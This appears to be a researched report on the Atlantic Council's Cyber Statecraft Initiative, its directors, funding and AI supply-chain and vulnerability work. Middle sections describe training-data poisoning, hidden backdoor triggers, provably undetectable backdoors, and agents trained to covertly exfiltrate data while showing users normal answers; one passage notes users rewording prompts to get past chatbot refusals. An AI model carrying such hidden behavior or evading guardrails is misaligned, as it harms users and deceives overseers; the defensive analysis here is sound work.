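# The Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative: its directors and its work on AI security

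## What is the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, and who has led it?

The Cyber Statecraft Initiative is a cyber policy program founded in 2011 by the Atlantic Council, an international affairs think tank in Washington, D.C. Its staff and outside fellows write reports, issue briefs and short commentaries on the security of computing systems and on how governments, companies and criminals use those systems against each other. They also hold events that bring officials and company executives together with engineers. On the program's web page, the Council describes its aim as developing strategies "to help shape the conduct of statecraft" and to make users of technology safer.

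The Initiative is one of five parts of the Atlantic Council Technology Programs. The others are the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online influence and digital repression; the GeoTech Center; the Democracy + Tech Initiative; and the Capacity Building Initiative. The Cyber Statecraft Initiative belonged to the Scowcroft Center, the Council's center for security strategy, until at least 2019, and was later part of the DFRLab for a time.

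A few terms recur in nearly everything the program publishes. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or method for doing so. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not had time to fix. Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, use and change. Commercial products depend heavily on it, but the maintainers, who look after a project and decide which changes to accept, are often volunteers.

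In cybersecurity, a supply chain is everything from outside that goes into a finished product. For software, that means borrowed code, the tools that build the program and the service that delivers updates. An attacker who gets into any of these can reach every customer at once. In March 2019, news broke that the computer maker ASUS had unwittingly sent its customers malicious software through its automatic updates. The Initiative held a panel on supply chains two days later, according to the Atlantic Council's *Event recaps* page. The AI supply chain also includes chips, cloud computing, data, people and a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves.

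### The directors

The Council launched the Initiative on April 19, 2011, with money from VeriSign, which runs the registry of .com addresses, and named Jason Healey as director. Healey had been an Air Force intelligence officer, worked on infrastructure protection at the White House and built a crisis management system for Goldman Sachs in Asia. Harmala (2011) wrote in the Council's press release, *Atlantic Council Launches Cyber Statecraft Initiative and Names Jason Healey as Director*, that the program would look for consensus among like-minded countries and that Healey would concentrate on norms, meaning shared expectations about what states may do to each other in cyberspace.

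Healey stayed until 2015. According to his Atlantic Council profile, he gave the program the mission of "Saving Cyberspace", meaning to keep the internet as open and free for later generations as it had been for its pioneers. He also edited *A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict from 1986 to 2012. A project with Zurich Insurance from these years used the 2008 financial crisis as its model. Before the crisis, analysts had assessed risk one institution at a time and missed how a shock in one market could bring down the rest. The Initiative's staff thought cybersecurity professionals were making the same mistake, and they looked to insurance and resilience to limit the damage.

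Joshua Corman took over in April 2016 and turned the program toward physical safety. He came from the software supply-chain company Sonatype, where he was chief technology officer, and had co-founded I Am The Cavalry, a grassroots group of security researchers. In its announcement, the Atlantic Council promised new attention to the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection) and better links with technical people. Beau Woods came with him as deputy.

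The Atlantic Council's *About the Cyber Statecraft Initiative* (2013) explains the reasoning. The page still has its original date, although the text describes events of 2016. An attack cut power in Ukraine in December 2015, and a month later ransomware disrupted patient care at a Los Angeles hospital. Someone also used poorly secured devices to knock out large parts of the US internet, then published the tools. Corman's team concluded that people with strong motives and little skill could now do serious harm. They planned an economic study of who should pay when the software in a device fails, because the liability rules for public safety conflict with those for software. The program still works on software liability a decade later.

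The next director, Klara Jordan, probably held the post for a year or a little less, though her dates have to be inferred. *Joshua Corman, Founder, I am The Cavalry*, a USENIX speaker page for a January 2018 conference, still listed Corman as director. By April 4 of that year he seems to have moved to the industrial software company PTC, which is given as his affiliation in Purdue University's listing for a talk, Corman (2018), *Symposium Closing Keynote*. Jordan was certainly director on September 12, 2018, when she moderated the panel described in the Atlantic Council's *Election Interference*. Reitinger, the chief executive of her next employer, reported her move in a blog post, *Yes, Cybersecurity is Really About People*. He gave no date for it but tied the news to the RSA Conference, an annual industry gathering, which suggests that she left in about March 2019.

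Jordan had risen to deputy director of the initiative before a spell at the security company FireEye. According to her Atlantic Council profile, she expanded the initiative's work in Europe and its student competition, the Cyber 9/12 Strategy Challenge. The name refers to the day after an imagined "cyber 9/11". Teams of students propose a government response to a major cyberattack and defend it before judges. The contest has outlasted four directors, and in 2025 the Technology Programs ran six competitions in three countries and trained 670 students, according to the Atlantic Council's annual report.

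### Trey Herr's tenure

The Council named Trey Herr director on July 18, 2019, and he later became senior director. He is a political scientist with a doctorate from George Washington University and a bachelor's degree in musical theatre and political science. Before becoming director, he was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard's Belfer Cybersecurity Project, where he studied cyber conflict and the discovery of vulnerabilities. He then went to Microsoft, where, according to the Atlantic Council (2019), he worked on cloud computing, supply chain security, data governance and vulnerability disclosure, the practice of reporting flaws so they can be fixed. While running the Initiative, he also became an assistant professor at American University's School of International Service.

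The program's agenda under Herr looks much like that Microsoft portfolio. In July 2020 he published *Deep impact* with June Lee, Will Loomis and Stewart Scott. According to its summary on the Atlantic Council's page for Scott, state-backed attacks through hijacked updates succeeded partly because of a continued failure to secure code-signing, the process by which a maker certifies that an update is genuine. By 2021 *trey herr*, a biography for the Swiss conference Swiss Cyber Storm, listed cloud computing policy first among his team's subjects, ahead of internet security, supply chain risk and cyber operations on the battlefield. Corman had already planned work on supply chains, and the 2019 announcement mentioned them. Herr added a steady run of research on software and cloud services themselves, while Corman had focused mostly on the devices and hospitals that depend on them.

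Spyware, software that secretly collects data from someone's phone or computer, became another large subject. In September 2024 Herr, Jen Roberts, Nitansha Bansal, Nancy Messieh and others published *Mythical Beasts*, which mapped 435 entities in the commercial spyware market across forty-two countries. DFRLab's *cyber statecraft initiative* page lists it along with an August 2024 brief on generative AI in software security by Maia Hamin, Jennifer Lin and Herr.

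Herr had left the directorship by early January 2026, when his Atlantic Council profile already described him as a former senior director. The profile gives no departure date, and older biographies from SC Media and DFRLab, the Council's sister site, still list him as director. None of the ten publications on the Initiative's page from September 2025 to March 2026 has his name on it, which would fit a departure in 2025, but directors often go months without publishing.

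The Council does not appear to have named a successor. A search on December 6, 2026, found no announcement, and the Initiative's page listed no director in early November.

### Who does the work now

Three associate directors run the program day to day. Sara Ann Brackett covers open-source security, software liability and supply-chain risk, according to her Atlantic Council profile, and has written the recent briefs on cloud infrastructure for AI. Jen Roberts leads the work on offensive cyber, meaning the people and companies who break into systems and sell the means to do it, and manages the *Mythical Beasts* series, according to her profile. Nitansha Bansal leads Data Rules, a project on how data governance and AI policy affect innovation, competitiveness and national security. The Council calls it "a flagship AI initiative" in her profile, and she works on it with technology, pharmaceutical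 and biotechnology companies. The Council still listed Roberts as an associate director in July 2026, Brackett in August and Bansal in November.

Nonresident fellows, who are affiliated with the Council but usually earn their living elsewhere, do much of the writing. Justin Sherman, the main author of its work on data in the AI supply chain, runs a research and advisory firm called Global Cyber Strategies. He also leads research on data brokers at Duke University, according to his Atlantic Council profile. Herr is now a nonresident senior fellow and published a brief with Martin Zuber in April 2026 on cloud computing for NATO surveillance.

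Two more of his former colleagues have made the same move from staff to nonresident fellow, according to their Atlantic Council profiles. Stewart Scott was a deputy director and is now also chief technology officer of a company called Editide. Emma Schroeder was an associate director. The program can still draw on their expertise, but it has lost much of its senior staff.

The associate directors report up to the leaders of the Technology Programs. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, the senior director, oversees all five efforts. According to her Atlantic Council profile, she was special assistant for AI at the National Science Foundation, a senior adviser in the White House science office and, earlier, research director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Graham Brookie, a former National Security Council official, is the vice president over the whole group and also runs the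 DFRLab, according to his DFRLab profile.

Under this arrangement, AI has gone from a minor topic in the program to its main one. Judging by titles and summaries, one of the ten publications on the Initiative's list for August to December 2024 was about AI. On the Atlantic Council's *Cyber Statecraft Initiative* page, three of the ten publications from September 2025 to March 2026 had the label "Artificial Intelligence", as did nine of the ten from April to September 2026. The last figure somewhat overstates the change, because two of the nine are round-ups of comment from experts across the Council.

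### Money and independence

VeriSign paid for the Initiative's work at the start, and other companies have done so since. Thales, the French defense and aerospace group, underwrote a report on aviation cybersecurity in November 2017, according to the Atlantic Council. Raytheon, the American arms maker, underwrote the program's Cyber Risk Wednesday events in 2019.

Who pays for it now is much harder to tell. The Council publishes a single donor list for the whole organization, sorted by size of gift, and does not assign the gifts to programs. In the Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026), the donors of $1 million or more include the US Departments of Defense and State, the embassy of the United Arab Emirates, the research organization MITRE and Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. Technology companies appear at almost every level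 below that:

| Cash support in 2025 | Technology and AI companies (selected) |
|---|---|
| $500,000 to $999,999 | Amazon Web Services |
| $250,000 to $499,999 | Google |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | Amazon.com, Meta, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Snowflake |
| $50,000 to $99,999 | NVIDIA, Palantir, Primer AI, Applied Intuition |
| $10,000 to $49,999 | Accrete AI, Vannevar Labs, Latent AI, Scale AI |

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Meta and Google, two of the largest technology donors, have cut back. The Atlantic Council's *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024) had listed Meta in the top band and Google in the second.

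Several of these companies have a direct interest in what the Initiative recommends. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell the cloud services whose security Brackett writes about. Roche, Pfizer and Merck also give to the Council, and the Initiative now publishes on health data and AI in the drug industry.

To address such worries, the Atlantic Council's *Intellectual Independence Policy* requires every donor to agree that the Council keeps control of the content and conclusions of sponsored work. The Council takes no positions, and its publications represent only their authors' views. For any gift of $250 or more, the Council's gift policy requires a letter with the condition on editorial control, and the Council publishes the donor's name. It does not normally accept anonymous money, though it makes exceptions for individuals. The 2025 donor list has five anonymous donors of $250,000 or more.

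Critics have criticized the Council mostly over foreign money and disclosure. The Human Rights Foundation's *a known unknown* put the Council's income from foreign governments at more than $20 million over six years. It also cited leaked emails showing that Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, had a chance to comment on a draft report about US policy toward Iran. In January 2023, Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of the Quincy Institute, a rival think tank, accused the Council of not disclosing conflicts of interest. Richard Davidson, the Council's director of strategic communications, replied that it had named its donors on its website, in its annual report and on signs at the event in question, and pointed to its four-star rating from Charity Navigator. The magazine answered that a charity can earn four stars without revealing anything about its donors.

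The Atlantic Council says that its management and a committee of its board must approve each source and purpose of foreign government funding, and that every agreement leaves the Council in control of the content. These rules help prevent donors from dictating conclusions, but they do much less about donors who read drafts early or authors who choose subjects with funders in mind. An annual list of donors also doesn't help someone who reads a single brief on cloud security and has no reason to suspect that three of the largest cloud companies fund the institution that published it.

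## How does it propose to secure the AI supply chain?

The Initiative's papers recommend that people who build and buy AI start with existing protections for ordinary data and software, then develop new ones for whatever those miss. *Securing data in the AI supply chain* (Sherman, 2025) explains this approach in the most detail.

He was arguing against Washington's habit of focusing on one kind of data at a time. In the late 2010s, officials and technology executives often said that data was the new oil and that the country with the most training data would lead in AI. Some argued that the United States therefore needed weak privacy laws to keep up with China. Attention later moved to model weights and the danger that China would steal them. By then, the privacy and security rules that lobbyists had resisted looked useful, because they also help protect weights.

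### Seven components, three ways to sort the risk

To keep the whole picture in view, Sherman divides the data side of the AI supply chain into seven components:

| Component | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples from which a model learns | Photos of cats and dogs |
| Testing data | Examples for measuring how well the trained model works | Photos the model has not seen before |
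| Model | The complete program that takes an input and produces an output | A translation program |
| Model architecture | The layout that determines how data flows through the model | ResNet, a 2015 design for image recognition |
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training | Numbers that link a self-driving car's sensor readings to steering and braking |
| Application programming interface (API) | Software that lets another program send data to a system and get data back | A link for submitting batches of images to a hosted model |
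| Software development kit (SDK) | Ready-made code that developers build into their own apps | Code in a phone app that sends a photo of a bird to a model and returns the species |

He includes APIs and SDKs, which aren't data, because so much data reaches models through them. He leaves out chips, computing power and people.

He then offers three ways to match a component with a protection. One is based on the state of the data. Weights stored on a server are at rest, training data being downloaded from a website is in motion, and testing data being run through a model is in processing. The US standards agency NIST already publishes controls for each state. Those for data at rest include encryption, offline storage and special hardware to hold the encryption keys. Data in processing is harder to protect because a computer usually has to decrypt data to work on it, so monitoring and access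 limits matter more.

Another way is to start from the attacker. Sherman borrows a US government formula in which risk depends on the threat, the vulnerability and the consequence. He imagines a university with a large store of health data and a gang of industrial spies who are good at breaking into routers and phones but can't decrypt large datasets. The university has too many devices to secure them all, but it can encrypt the data, take it offline where possible and store the keys separately. A start-up that fears a Chinese military hacker can't count on encryption in the same way, so it might also plant false copies of its weights. This method requires a lot of knowledge about one's enemies, which few small organizations have, though they can buy some of it from security firms.

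The last approach is to vet suppliers, much as banks vet their customers. A buyer finds out who owns a supplier, where it is incorporated and how well it protects its own systems, then writes security terms into the contract and asks for audits. Some buyers also ask for an AI bill of materials, a list of what went into a system. Sherman admits that this is difficult when companies keep their data secret or take it from free websites with unclear origins.

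### Poisoned data and hidden behavior

Ordinary controls cover many of the risks on this map, including theft, leaks and interception, but Sherman found two that they do not adequately cover. The first is poisoning, in which an attacker puts harmful examples into training data. The second is a neural backdoor, hidden behavior that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. An attacker can plant one through the training data or by altering the model's architecture.

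Encryption and access controls determine who can read or change a file. They help against an attacker who breaks in to alter a dataset after a company has collected it, but not if the data was already poisoned on a public web page when the company copied it. They don't remove a backdoor either, because the harmful behavior is part of the model and remains there even when an authorized user opens an intact, properly encrypted file and runs it as intended.

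Poisoning takes less effort than researchers had assumed, because an attacker doesn't need to control a certain percentage of the training data. According to *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (model weights), even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

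Sherman recommends filtering training data and testing models for backdoors, and says both need more research. Testing has since improved. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft's scanner caught 36 of 41 language models with a backdoor that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It did less well when the planted behavior was writing insecure code, which varies from case to case, and it may miss triggers that depend on context. Other methods look for traces of a trigger without activating it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model that repeated a hateful phrase whenever a prompt began with a deployment marker. The paper's method ranked a group of phrases about deployment highest among the suspected triggers, though none of them triggered the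 behavior.

Testing also has a mathematical limit. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for one class of networks, a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no test can reliably detect, even if the tester can see every weight. The trainer rigs the random numbers in the network's first layer so that they conceal a secret pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can add it to an input, which changes the input a great deal but the output very little. The rigged numbers are statistically almost identical to honestly generated ones, so extra computing power doesn't help the tester tell them apart. The proof requires a fixed random first layer and limits on how far later layers can stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Most commercial language models aren't built that way, but the result means that a buyer can't always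 rely on testing instead of trusting whoever trained the model.

### Example: a hospital buys a diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital buys a model for detecting tumors in chest scans. The model runs on the vendor's cloud, and the hospital sends it scans through an API.

The API is the easy part to secure. Patient scans sent through it are data in motion, so the hospital encrypts them and limits which staff and machines may connect. It can also require the vendor to do the same and accept an audit.

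The hospital's testing data is a set of its own past scans with known diagnoses. Between tests the scans are data at rest, so encryption, offline storage and access limits all apply. If the hospital keeps the scans from the vendor, the vendor can't tune the model to them.

The vendor holds the model's weights. Encryption and access controls make them harder to steal. A cryptographic signature can show that nobody has swapped the file since the vendor approved it, but not whether the approved model already had a backdoor.

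The controls offer little protection against poisoned training data. If someone upstream added scans with a small mark in one corner and labeled them all healthy, including those with tumors, the model would learn that the mark means healthy. It would still pass the hospital's tests if none of those scans had the mark. The hospital can ask the vendor to attest that it filters its data, as Sherman suggests, but an honest vendor could sign that statement without knowing about the poisoned scans. Microsoft's scanner is of little use because its published results are for language models. The hospital's best remaining protection is probably a radiologist who still looks at the scans, a safeguard the framework does not include.

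### What changes with agents

Sherman left out AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using tools such as email or a database, because their permissions and partial autonomy would have complicated the framework. The omission doesn't affect the hospital's scan reader, but it matters a great deal if the hospital also buys an agent that opens patient records and books follow-up appointments.

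*SilentCall* (2026) trained an agent on pairs of conversations that differed only in that the poisoned copy had a system date in 2026 and an extra tool call that sent data out. The user saw the same answer either way, so a hospital that checked only the answers would miss the leak. Access controls alone wouldn't stop it, because the agent has permission to read the records. Filters may not help much either. *SilentCall* describes related work in which Zhang and Pei (2026) had agents leak users' information through disguised search requests, and two guardrail programs failed to stop them.

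Supplier checks, logs and tight API permissions still apply to agents. But the framework's seven components do not include an agent's memory, its tools or the outside text it reads as it works. More importantly, the framework classifies risks to data, while much of the danger from an agent comes from what it is allowed to do. That is a serious gap by late 2026, and the framework needs at least a list of each agent's permissions.

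*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a British taxonomy by the innovation company Plexal and GCSCC, a cybersecurity center at Oxford University, divides the supply chain into five layers: hardware, computing infrastructure, an "AI core" (data, algorithms and models), deployment, and the interfaces that connect a system to its users. It also identifies eleven "grey zones" across these layers where responsibility is unclear. One is agent ecosystems, because outside plugins can bring in components that nobody has checked. Another is staff using AI tools unofficially.

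The British map is better for finding out who is responsible for what, and Sherman's is better for choosing a control once responsibility is clear. Plexal and GCSCC also warn that an attacker may poison a model after it has passed its safety checks, during fine-tuning, the later training that adapts it to a task. Their main remedy for backdoors is a bill of materials, or list of ingredients, along with monitoring and blocks on known triggers. The list would help the hospital trace a bad dataset after someone discovers it, but wouldn't show that the data was poisoned. Many organizations couldn't write such a list today. In a survey of 18 people from 13 organizations, 78% reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The sample is tiny, but it included people from Microsoft, Cisco and BAE Systems, who should know more than most.

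### Does it matter where the cloud is?

AI developers usually train and run models on rented cloud computers, so anyone who breaks into the cloud may also reach the models' weights and data. Many governments try to reduce this risk by requiring local data centers or excluding foreign providers. Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, argues that they should judge a cloud by its technical protections, because location is a poor guide to security. A badly configured server, for example, is as easy to break into in a local data center as in a foreign one.

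She also gives cases in which location rules did harm or had to be suspended. Before the Russian invasion, Ukraine suspended its rules and moved essential government data abroad, where missiles couldn't destroy it. Portugal's data regulator fined the national statistics institute €4.3 million over its use of Cloudflare, an American network security company, for the census. The US Defense Department restricted who could work on its cloud systems. Microsoft got around the restriction with "digital escorts", people with security clearances but little technical skill who supervised engineers, some of them in China.

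Brackett prefers continuous verification. Under the "zero trust" approach, a system checks every request for access, like a building with a lock on each room as well as on the front door. Confidential computing goes further by running work in an isolated part of the hardware and letting customers check remotely that nobody has tampered with the code or data.

The best argument for national control is that, under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a warrant can demand data that an American provider controls, wherever it is stored. A European government may reasonably worry about that even if the provider's security is perfect. France's SecNumCloud certification therefore restricts foreign ownership as well as location, though eight EU countries opposed extending such rules across the union. A local office also gives regulators someone to hold to account. Brackett replies that the act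 restated existing law and kept the warrant requirement, and she wants Congress to publish more about what US agencies request. This might reassure an ally, but only one that trusts American courts.

Technical protections that keep data unreadable even to the provider could settle much of this dispute, but Brackett acknowledges that one of them, confidential computing, is not yet widely available or affordable. Customers can keep their encryption keys with another company, but then they have to trust that company too, and attackers have repeatedly targeted firms that manage keys and identities. Brackett argues persuasively that location is a poor measure of security, but her case that governments can do without legal control in the meantime is much weaker.

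Her evidence on cost also calls for some caution, because she treats filings by industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, as proof that location rules are expensive. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would bear much of that expense, and all three fund the Council. But she wants to require cloud providers to share security data with governments, which the providers may not welcome.

### How cloud flaws stay out of sight

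Customers need information about a cloud's flaws to judge its security, but they get very little. In *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, Brackett (2026) followed those flaws from discovery to repair.

Outside researchers find many of the security flaws and report them for a reward. Google's cloud reward program paid out $3,574,399 in a year. These programs are voluntary, and the companies don't have to publish what they learn.

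Disclosure of cloud flaws is even patchier. Software flaws normally get a public identifier, called a CVE, and an entry in the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's catalog of known flaws. Cloud providers often skip this when they can fix a flaw without any action by customers. Microsoft and Google promised in 2024 to issue identifiers for critical flaws, but the companies themselves judge which flaws are critical. CISA, the US civilian cyber defense agency, keeps a separate list of flaws that attackers have used, and a flaw without an identifier can't be added to it. In March 2026 that list had 1,551 entries, compared with 339,010 in the NIST database. Its short length makes it a useful guide to what to fix first, but it leaves out many flaws in cloud services.

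Cloud companies fix flaws separately, and when a researcher finds a flaw in one cloud, nobody systematically checks the others, though they may well have it too. The security firm Wiz found similar flaws in Microsoft's and Google's versions of PostgreSQL, a popular database, although the two companies had built their versions independently. In July 2025 Wiz also found a flaw in an NVIDIA toolkit that let a program break out of its container, the sealed compartment in which it runs. The flaw affected customers of different clouds because they relied on the same toolkit.

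The PostgreSQL case shows how a public record would help other providers find the same mistake, even if customers gain little from hearing about a flaw their own provider has already fixed. More entries could burden a database that already has a backlog. More funding would help with that, and Brackett asks Congress to fund both catalogs properly.

She also wants the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director to lead a shared, government-backed effort to collect data on cloud flaws, giving priority to flaws that several large providers have in common. She wants Congress to bring back the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents until it was dissolved in early 2025, and give it subpoena power. She also wants Congress to renew the 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats. She proposes that the United States and Britain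 first align their reporting practices, then work with the EU.

These findings complicate *Cloudbusting*'s proposal to judge providers by technical trust instead of location. A government can look up where a company is based in a few minutes, but it can't easily compare providers' security as long as they decide which flaws to reveal. The proposal would therefore require disclosure first.

### Defining the chain, and Chinese open models

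*Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), a June brief for the Council's commission on AI, widens the focus from data and clouds to the whole chain. Brackett defines the chain as the physical and virtual resources needed to develop and deploy AI models, including raw materials and manufacturing capacity. She wants the US government to agree on a definition and to state which parts of the chain each of its programs covers. Officials can't set priorities if the definition is too broad, and they miss risks if it is too narrow. She expects that without agreement, agencies will duplicate each other's work and still run short of resources.

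Her definition of the AI supply chain is broad enough to include both a mine and a chatbot, so most of the benefit would have to come from assigning parts of the chain to particular programs. The brief begins to do this with separate recommendations on chips, data and open-source code.

Brackett's most contentious proposal is to treat the spread of Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download, as a supply-chain issue. In 2025, downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, overtook those of American ones. Airbnb, Pinterest and Notion have built Chinese models into their products. She also cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose leaders say about 80% of the start-ups they see using open-source AI use Chinese models. That figure leaves out start-ups that rent closed models, and it comes from a single investor.

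She compares the question of whose models the world uses to that of whose equipment runs its telephone networks. The comparison is only partly right. A company that downloads a model can run it on its own machines, where the developer can't read the company's data or switch the model off. Replacing a model is also usually easier than replacing a telephone network. But any backdoor would be downloaded with the weights, and a company that depends on regular new releases would have a problem if they stopped.

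Brackett's remedies are fairly mild. She wants more computing power for American academics and nonprofits that build open models, federal evaluations of Chinese ones, and purchasing guidance that considers a model's origin for sensitive government work. Treating models differently by origin is in tension with her argument against judging clouds by nationality, though she acknowledged there that a provider's origin is useful information. The two positions are consistent if a Chinese origin leads to closer testing rather than an automatic ban, but testing can't rule out every problem with a model.

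## What does it say about AI that finds software flaws, and about protecting open-source code?

In early 2024, the Initiative's writers saw no sign that AI was better than existing tools at finding software flaws. In June 2026, Brackett wrote that the cost of finding and exploiting a flaw had "collapsed". By then her main concern was who would fix all the flaws that AI was finding, since much of that work falls to open-source maintainers.

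### From doubt to alarm

In *Hacking with AI*, Hamin and Scott (2024) objected to treating hacking as a single skill and divided an attack into five phases: gathering information, getting in, gaining wider access, doing the damage or theft, and avoiding detection. For each phase, they asked whether generative AI made skilled attackers more effective, which matters most for espionage, and whether it let unskilled people take part, which matters most for the volume of crime.

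AI helped most with tricking people, for example by writing messages in a language the attacker doesn't speak or imitating a voice. But in two studies, people clicked links in AI-written emails less often than links in emails written by experienced humans. AI was of little use for finding flaws. In a 2023 test on Java code, GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, did not do significantly better than a program that guessed according to how common each flaw was.

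Hamin and Scott also ran a small experiment in June 2023. Four people, three of whom had never written code, worked through online hacking puzzles with either ChatGPT or a search engine. ChatGPT helped them produce working commands faster, but they were bad at noticing its mistakes. It refused to answer some questions, and several participants got around this by rewording them. Four people are too few to measure much, but many others had reported the same weakness. Hamin and Scott advised officials to assume that safeguards do little until developers prove otherwise.

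They also listed developments that might call for more urgent policy, including a model that could find zero-days more efficiently than people or existing tools.

Herr, who was still director, worried more about haste. His February 2025 essay, *What's missing from the AI debate?*, was about AI in general, not hacking. He described an intellectual, political and financial bubble, with about half of new venture capital in 2024 going to AI. He called AI a "systems problem" because chips, networks, memory and training methods all affect one another, so a faster chip may only move the bottleneck to the network. A single impressive release, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, is weak evidence of who is ahead. He urged policymakers to put each development in context and admit how little anyone knew about turning AI into national power. The essay also disclosed that Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon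 and Microsoft fund the Technology Programs, a detail missing from the Council's general donor list.

A patient approach was poor preparation for how quickly AI improved at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

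In May 2026, Google reported the first known case of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day. The flaw would have let them get around two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said there were "probably many more out there", according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

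Jen Roberts considered what AI that finds software flaws would mean for spyware firms in *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*. These firms topped Google's 2025 list of groups exploiting zero-days, ahead of governments such as China's. Some hold several zero-days in reserve because phone makers keep fixing them. A shortage of people who can find new ones has held the industry back.

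Roberts expects cheaper zero-days to let existing vendors expand and new ones start with less money. Governments could also build their own tools instead of buying them, and criminals could use tools that once required an expert. Two kits for breaking into iPhones, Coruna and DarkSword, have already reached criminal groups, though she doesn't show that AI played a part. She wants the US government to fund trials of defensive AI and keep up sanctions on spyware vendors. But she says sanctions will hurt vendors less as costs fall, because they will have less money to recover.

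### Brackett's case against the AI labs

A month later, in *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026), Brackett wrote about the people who have to fix the flaws. Her main figures came from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Anthropic also used the model itself to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The scan produced 23,019 findings, of which 6,202 were of high or critical severity by the model's estimate. Anthropic had told maintainers about 1,596 flaws in 281 projects, and 97 of those flaws had patches.

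To show how far costs had fallen, Brackett cited an earlier Claude model that found a flaw in the Firefox browser in twenty minutes. Mythos Preview then turned newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. She gives no earlier price for comparison, and the $2,000 doesn't include finding the flaw. Still, other evidence supports her. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Firefox's developer Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found with the earlier model two versions before.

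Even a mistaken report takes up a maintainer's time, because someone has to check whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that the number of security reports had doubled in a year. Attackers can also get in without using flaws in the code. The malicious packages known as Shai-Hulud and Miasma spread between projects by targeting maintainers' accounts and the systems that release updates. Brackett therefore argues that finding and disclosing flaws will probably fail as a strategy if nobody looks after the projects themselves.

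She asks AI labs for transparency and restraint. Transparency means publishing what they learn from their experiments on open-source code, including which kinds of flaws turn up, which kinds of projects and programming languages are more secure, what it costs to find a flaw, and how often labs and maintainers are in touch. Labs could combine the data and remove project names so attackers wouldn't learn about unfixed flaws. When she wrote, Anthropic had revealed the details of only 27 of 1,611 entries on its dashboard.

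Restraint means labs shouldn't use open-source projects as a testing ground for their own benefit, or use their findings to win corporate customers. She approves of having outside firms check findings before maintainers see them, and of prioritizing flaws that attackers are already using.

She also wants labs to give maintainers infrastructure, guidance and direct help. She sees a start in the $12.5 million in grants that the Linux Foundation announced in March 2026, funded by Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two open-source security bodies, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), manage the grants, which help maintainers sort through reports and fix flaws. Labs also have a selfish reason to pay. In April 2026, an attack on an open-source package reached a developer tool at OpenAI and could have let the attackers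 misuse the certificate that verifies its Mac software.

Transparency is much easier to enforce than restraint. Anyone can check whether a lab has published its data, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it scanned a project to protect it or to advertise a model. Restraint can also leave people less safe, because if a lab holds back reports to avoid overloading maintainers, an attacker with a similar model could still find the flaws. One workable rule would be to let maintainers set the pace of reports, except when attackers are already using a flaw.

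### How many flaws get fixed?

By Brackett's figures, about 6% of the reported flaws had patches in mid-2026. The figures don't show how many of the rest would never be fixed.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Many reports were still within the usual 90 days that finders give maintainers before publishing a flaw. Some maintainers patch a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic may miss the fix. Maintainers were also so overloaded that some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

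The total is also a poor base for a percentage, because by late May Anthropic had sent out 1,129 findings without reviewing them, at maintainers' request, and some of those may not have been real flaws. The patched share was higher among flaws rated high or critical, at 75 of 530, or 14%. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but an average taken so early probably includes only the quick fixes.

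The estimate of 6,202 serious flaws should also be lowered. Reviewers checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical in severity. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be confirmed as serious.

By November the 90 days had run out for every flaw in Brackett's figures. That month Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 217 flaws marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. By that count, 4% were fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a higher count from the company, 629 patched out of 5,087, or 12%. Garrity had already noticed such a gap in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are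 Starting to Trickle In* (2026).

| 2026 | Findings | Patched, by Anthropic's overall count | Marked fixed in its ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 23,019 | 97 | – |
| September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| November | 37,966 | 629 | 217 |

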